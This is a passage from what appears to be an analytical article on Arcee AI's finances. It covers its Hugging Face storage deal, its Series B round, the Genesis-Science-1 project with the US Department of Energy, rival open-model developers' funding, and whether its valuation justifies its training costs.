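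Another of Arcee's partnerships is an expense rather than a source of revenue. In *Why we made Hugging Face the home for everything we build*, Atkins (2026) announced a "multi-million-dollar strategic partnership" in June. Arcee pays Hugging Face to store its models, datasets and records of agents' work, so that it can train on whichever cloud is cheapest. The title of Hugging Face's own post, *Arcee Becomes the First Major American AI Lab to Replace AWS S3* (listed under Plushcap), confirms that the deal replaces storage from Amazon.

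Atkins wrote that Hugging Face would exclusively hold every private model Arcee trains and every proprietary dataset it curates. A customer who hires Arcee to keep control of its data may want to ask whether that includes the model Arcee trains for it. According to Garfinkle and Dina, Nvidia is buying Hugging Face for almost $13 billion. Nvidia, which supplies Arcee's chips and publishes competing open models, would then also own the storage for Arcee's private work.

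### Does giving the model away bring in paid work?

Arcee argues that free weights attract users, some of whom need help, and that the company that made the model can help them best.

Free weights attract attention. By June 2026 Arcee had published more than 200 models, which had been downloaded millions of times. Atkins called open source "an unbelievable marketing tactic". But Arcee hasn't disclosed how many users became customers, and interest in its largest model may be modest. At some point after the licence change in May, the page for Trinity-Large-Thinking showed 3,978 downloads in the previous month. One download can serve a whole company, so the count is only a rough measure of use.

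The evidence that customers need help is much stronger, and the best of it is Fireworks' revenue. But that revenue comes from running models as well as customising them, and Fireworks doesn't depend on any one model. Large companies can also do the work themselves.

I am least convinced by the claim that a model's maker is best at customising it. Having Trinity's training data gives Arcee an advantage when a customer needs more pretraining. But Atkins expects most jobs to start from the finished model, and a competent rival can do those with only the published weights. The rival can also choose a stronger open model. Arcee can do that too, as it did for years, but then the $20 million it spent on its own model gives it no advantage.

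Even with plenty of demand, Arcee could end up as a consultancy. Suppose a project keeps two researchers busy for three months. At $300,000 a year each, they cost $150,000. If the customer pays $400,000, Arcee keeps $250,000, so it would need 80 such projects to earn back $20 million. Its 14 researchers could finish 28 a year, so this would take almost three years, and none of them could work on the next model during that time.

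Arcee wants to avoid this by selling tools. According to TBPN Digest's *Arcee AI launches 400B-parameter sovereign US language model* (2026), Arcee planned to let customers customise models themselves through software and APIs, on hardware Arcee provides. It could sell more tools without hiring more researchers, but it would need many customers. If it hosted customised copies of Mini and added 50% to the GPU cost, it would earn about $10,000 a year from each copy. To make $20 million, it would need to host about 2,000 copies for a year. Fireworks already sells a similar service on a far larger scale.

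Closed models are also improving fast, and switching to a newer one can take a customer minutes. In January, Lambert, who became a research adviser to Arcee in June, asked Atkins whether this put open models at a disadvantage. Atkins thought it mattered little to customers who self-host for privacy or legal reasons. That is probably right, but it leaves Arcee with a smaller market. Newer models also matter less for narrow jobs such as reading a wholesaler's invoices, where a cleverer model adds little once the current one is accurate enough.

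Customers with broader needs will want to change models every so often. They can reuse the examples and automatic checks from the first project to train the next model, which makes switching easier. Unless the contract gives Arcee some rights over that material, they could just as easily choose Qwen or Gemma next and hire another company to do the work.

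## Paying for the next model

In September 2026 Arcee announced a Series B round, reportedly of at least $150 million, three times the total it had raised before. That is probably enough to train one to three models larger than Trinity Large. The round also valued the company at about $1 billion, which makes its 2025 gamble look good on paper but doesn't show that the odds were good at the time or that the models can earn back their cost.

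### Why one release is not enough

Trinity-Large-Thinking had only a few months to attract new customers before better open models came out, and there is no sign that sales had covered its cost by then.

Arcee won't have to pay again for everything that went into its first model. It still has its training software, engineers who have been through a failed run, its method for balancing the model's experts, and 3 trillion tokens of unused text. But it will have to pay for GPU time again, which was probably the largest item in the budget.

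Arcee could put off the next big run by post-training Trinity's base model again, as Z.ai did with GLM-4.5. That works for a while, but Trinity's base was designed to match a base model from July 2025. Arcee could also stop pretraining and go back to adapting other companies' models, but McQuade wants to keep pretraining. He told Garfinkle that Arcee is chasing Z.ai's GLM Flash, not Laguna, US company Poolside's open model family.

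### Looking for $200 million

Early in 2026, Forbes reported that Arcee wanted to raise $200 million to train a trillion-parameter model. According to a summary by AI CERTs, a seller of AI certification courses, the pitch was at an early stage and Arcee hoped for a valuation above $1 billion, including the new money. Arcee had about $10 million left at the time.

Arcee's pitch depended on demand that Chinese companies were already meeting. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Forbes that roughly 20% of AI startups used open models and that about 80% of those used Chinese ones. Those startups could be a large market for a US company to win back, but they were already getting good models for free.

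AI CERTs also writes that, according to Arcee, training a trillion-parameter model would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That seems too high for a single run. If Arcee kept the same share of parameters active as in Trinity Large, a trillion-parameter model would use about 33 billion per token. The table gives estimates of the cost of pretraining it on B300s, assuming the chips work as efficiently as they did for that model. The estimates use DataCrunch's price from November 2025 and a higher one that Nebius listed later.

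| Training text | Arithmetic compared with Trinity Large | GPU-hours | Cost at $4.95 an hour | Cost at $9.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 trillion tokens, as before | 2.5 times | 4.1 million | $20 million | $39 million |
| 43 trillion tokens, in proportion to size | 6.3 times | 10.2 million | $51 million | $97 million |

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from July 2025, is a precedent for the cheaper row. It has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. "Hundreds of millions" makes more sense as a budget for the whole company over a year or two, including staff, data, experiments and a lot more reinforcement learning.

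### "Every tier-one VC pretty much said no"

McQuade said this to The Wall Street Journal for a 2 August article, which PYMNTS quotes in *AI Startups Try to Counter Chinese Models as VC Interest Wanes*. According to 凤凰网科技's summary of the same article, many investors refused because they doubted that a company giving away its models could earn real revenue, while others worried that good open models would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic.

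Joe Floyd, a partner at Emergence Capital who helped Arcee look for money, said investors kept telling him they didn't want open models to succeed because they held stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic. He called it an excuse. Many funds do have this conflict of interest, though. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) reports that the two companies took more than 60% of the venture money committed to US startups in the first half of the year.

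Still, that can't be the whole explanation. Lightspeed, one of Anthropic's larger venture investors, also joined a $2 billion round for Reflection AI, another US startup that promised open models. Floyd's firm owns part of Arcee, so he has a reason to prefer an explanation unrelated to Arcee's quality. Trinity-Large-Thinking's low ranking in independent tests could also have put off some investors.

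McQuade was also in a better position in August than the quote suggests. According to 凤凰网科技, Arcee already expected to close a new funding round soon.

### What the Series B announcement left out

Arcee announced the funding round on 16 September, but several of the reported figures come from Fortune, where Garfinkle broke the story. Dina distinguishes between Arcee's announcement and Fortune's reporting.

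| Detail | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The round values Arcee at more than $1 billion | Arcee's announcement |
| Vista Equity Partners, Cambium Capital and Emergence Capital led it | Arcee's announcement |
| The valuation was $1 billion before the new money | Fortune, without saying who supplied the figure |
| Arcee raised at least $150 million | An unnamed source who spoke to Fortune |
| Share terms, and any part paid in computing credits | Not disclosed |

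These figures are consistent. If investors put in $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion, the company was worth $1.15 billion afterwards and they received about 13% of it. That is close to the price Arcee had reportedly asked for. Because the amount raised was given as "at least" $150 million, Arcee may have raised the full $200 million it sought or up to a quarter less.

The other investors were AI10 Ventures, Hitachi, IAG, Microsoft's M12, P7 (presumably Prosperity7) and Wipro. At least five of the nine firms already owned shares in Arcee. Vista apparently did not, but its software companies could use Arcee's models. This fits McQuade's complaint, because much of the money came from existing shareholders and from companies with a business reason to want a US open model.

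### Genesis-Science-1

Arcee had already committed to a much larger model. On 22 July it announced Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model for scientific research that it is developing with the US Department of Energy. The model is meant to be in the trillion-parameter class and to build on the next generation of Trinity. Its intended uses include modernising old Fortran programs, restarting simulations that stopped halfway and working out which of several conflicting results to trust.

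Under the plan in Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), scientists at the department's national laboratories supply reviewed material, such as simulation logs and research software, define the tasks and judge the results. Arcee has to find the computing power, train the model and release it. Neither Arcee nor the department mentions any payment to Arcee, and Garfinkle reports that some of the Series B will go towards the partnership. So Arcee's investors appear to be paying for most of a public research model.

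It is unclear how Arcee got the chips. It wrote in one of its two posts about the project that it "has secured the compute", and in the other, published at about the same time, that it "will secure" it. The cheapest version of such a run would have cost about $20 million, twice what Arcee had left in January, so the company probably relied on credit, help from a supplier or the funding round it was about to close.

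In return, Arcee gets access to the laboratories' records of failed runs and half-finished work, which few rivals have and which could be very useful for training agents. A government partner may also reassure other cautious customers. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) lists Arcee as the only partner so far in its open-models programme, but is inviting others to join. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported in May that the department had picked a competitor, Reflection, for related work providing models to the national laboratories.

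Arcee promised to release the weights and a technical report before the end of 2026. By early December it had announced neither. The schedule was tight because the department asked for the first batch of pretraining text by 28 August, and even the smaller run in the table would take 83 days on a cluster the size of Trinity Large's. A run that started then would have ended in late November, before any post-training. Arcee could have saved time by renting more GPUs, or starting on general text and adding the scientific material later.

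### How other US developers pay for open models

Arcee's rivals have either far more venture capital or a backer who doesn't need the models to earn money.

| Developer | Main source of money | Disclosed scale |
|---|---|---|
| Arcee | Venture capital and corporate investors | About $200 million raised, if the Series B was $150 million |
| Reflection AI | Venture capital, including a large investment from Nvidia | More than $2 billion raised |
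| Poolside | Nvidia, Bain Capital, DST and others | Valued at $12 billion |
| Ai2 | Philanthropy and grants | $152 million awarded in 2025 for one project |
| Nvidia | Its own chip sales | No separate figure for its open models |

Reflection had about 60 people when it raised $2 billion in October 2025. eWeek's *Ex-DeepMind Staff Raise $2B to Challenge China's AI Edge* describes a business plan much like Arcee's: give away the weights, keep the data private and sell to large companies and governments. By August 2026 Reflection had raised about 40 times as much as Arcee but had yet to release its first open model. Investors backed Reflection for its founders' record at Google DeepMind and the size of its plan. Arcee found it much harder to raise money, even though it had published working models.

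Poolside is weaker evidence that investors like open models. The company only recently shifted its whole focus to them, according to Newcomer's *Soaring Costs Prompt Fresh Interest*, so its backers may have invested in something else. Co-founder Eiso Kant calls the change ideological, because he thinks three companies have too much control over AI.

Ai2, a non-profit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, has no shareholders to repay. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation awarded it $75 million to build open models for science, and Nvidia added $77 million, partly as B300 machines. The total is about the same as Arcee's reported Series B, but Ai2 didn't have to sell shares to get it. Ai2 can also publish its training data, which a company might want to keep for itself. Ai2 (2025) reports that Artificial Analysis ranked its Olmo 3 32B Think first for openness.

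Nvidia has the most secure position. Every open model needs chips to run on, so Nvidia can give away its Nemotron models, back several competitors at once, and still profit from the hardware. It has invested in Reflection, Poolside and Thinking Machines Lab, which released its first open model in July. It also joined a $130 million round for Prime Intellect, Arcee's training partner, according to Intel Capital's *Prime Intellect Raises $130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*. Nvidia is not among the named investors in Arcee's Series B.

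Arcee has to make money from its models, but it competes with Nvidia and Ai2, which don't. Even if demand for US open models grows as fast as McQuade hopes, those two can keep the price of weights at zero indefinitely by giving theirs away.

### What $150 million buys

If the next model costs five or ten times as much as Trinity Large, the total depends on which costs grow by that much. The estimates below start from $8 million for the main training run and $20 million for the whole effort.

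| What grows | Five times | Share of $150 million | Ten times | Share of $150 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main run, counted alone | $40 million | 27% | $80 million | 53% |
| The main run, with the other $12 million unchanged | $52 million | 35% | $92 million | 61% |
| Everything | $100 million | 67% | $200 million | 133% |

The middle row is probably too low, because Arcee's post-training needs to improve and it will have more staff to pay. The bottom row is too high unless the company hires five times as many people. At five times the cost, the funding round would pay for between one and a half and almost three models, before counting any revenue. At ten times the cost, it might not pay for even one.

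In the bottom row, a fivefold increase would take 67% of the new money, the same share of its cash that Arcee risked in 2025. The company would have $50 million left instead of $10 million, but its monthly bills would also be higher. It would have to raise money again within a year or two, and investors would judge it on a model that was already ageing.

A startup can roughly estimate the cash it needs by multiplying the total cost of a model by the number of models it will release before sales are likely to cover the next one. For Arcee, that number is at least two, because sales of Trinity didn't cover the cost of Genesis-Science-1.

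### Does the valuation vindicate the decision?

There is a good case that Arcee's spending on models raised the company's value. Before the Series B, Arcee was valued at $240 million, according to 凤凰网科技. It then spent $20 million on models, and investors valued it at $1 billion before adding their own money. By then Arcee had given up most of its service business, so investors were mostly buying the models and the team that built them. A company that only adapted other people's models would also have been an unlikely choice to build Genesis-Science-1. The investors put in their money after a chance to see accounts that outsiders can't.

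But a gamble can pay off and still have been a bad one. A simple calculation shows what the odds needed to be. Assume that success made Arcee worth $1 billion, that failure would have made it worthless, and that without the gamble it would have stayed at $240 million. The gamble then breaks even at a 24% chance of success:

$240 million ÷ $1,000 million = 24%

If the service business was worth only $100 million, a 10% chance would have been enough. That lower value is plausible because the $240 million figure probably dates from the July 2025 round, when Arcee was already promising investors its own large model.

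So the odds of success didn't have to be very good. We can't work them out from the valuation, but the history of the run gives some idea. The first attempts collapsed, and Arcee never learned which of its repairs had worked. After training the model, Arcee also had to find new investors, and most of those it asked said no. If Vista had said no too, the company might have been sold cheaply, even though it had made the same decision and built the same model. My guess is that the chance of succeeding at both the training and the fundraising was above 24%, but not by much.

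Other startups' results would help in judging Arcee's chances, but the record is skewed towards successes and very large failures. Inflection AI raised about $1.5 billion and Adept more than $400 million to train their own models. In 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's leaders and much of its staff, and Amazon did the same with Adept. Those cases made the news because of the sums involved. A company with 30 employees that lost $20 million on a failed training run might close without anyone writing about it, so nobody can say how many such companies there were for each one that, like Arcee, released a model.

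The $1 billion valuation may also overstate what Arcee is worth. It comes from multiplying all the company's shares by the price of the newest ones, which often carry extra rights, such as being repaid first in a sale. In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev found that the reported valuations of 135 US startups valued at $1 billion or more averaged 48% above fair value. If Arcee's is inflated by that much and the earlier $240 million is not, the break-even chance rises from 24% to about 36%. The share price also reflects only the opinions of investors who agreed to invest.

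A company's valuation mainly reflects the income investors expect it to earn. Fireworks raised money in July at a valuation of $17.5 billion, 17.5 times its annualised revenue of $1 billion. At the same ratio, a company valued at $1.15 billion would have annual revenue of about $66 million. Arcee's last known annual revenue was $2 million, in 2024.
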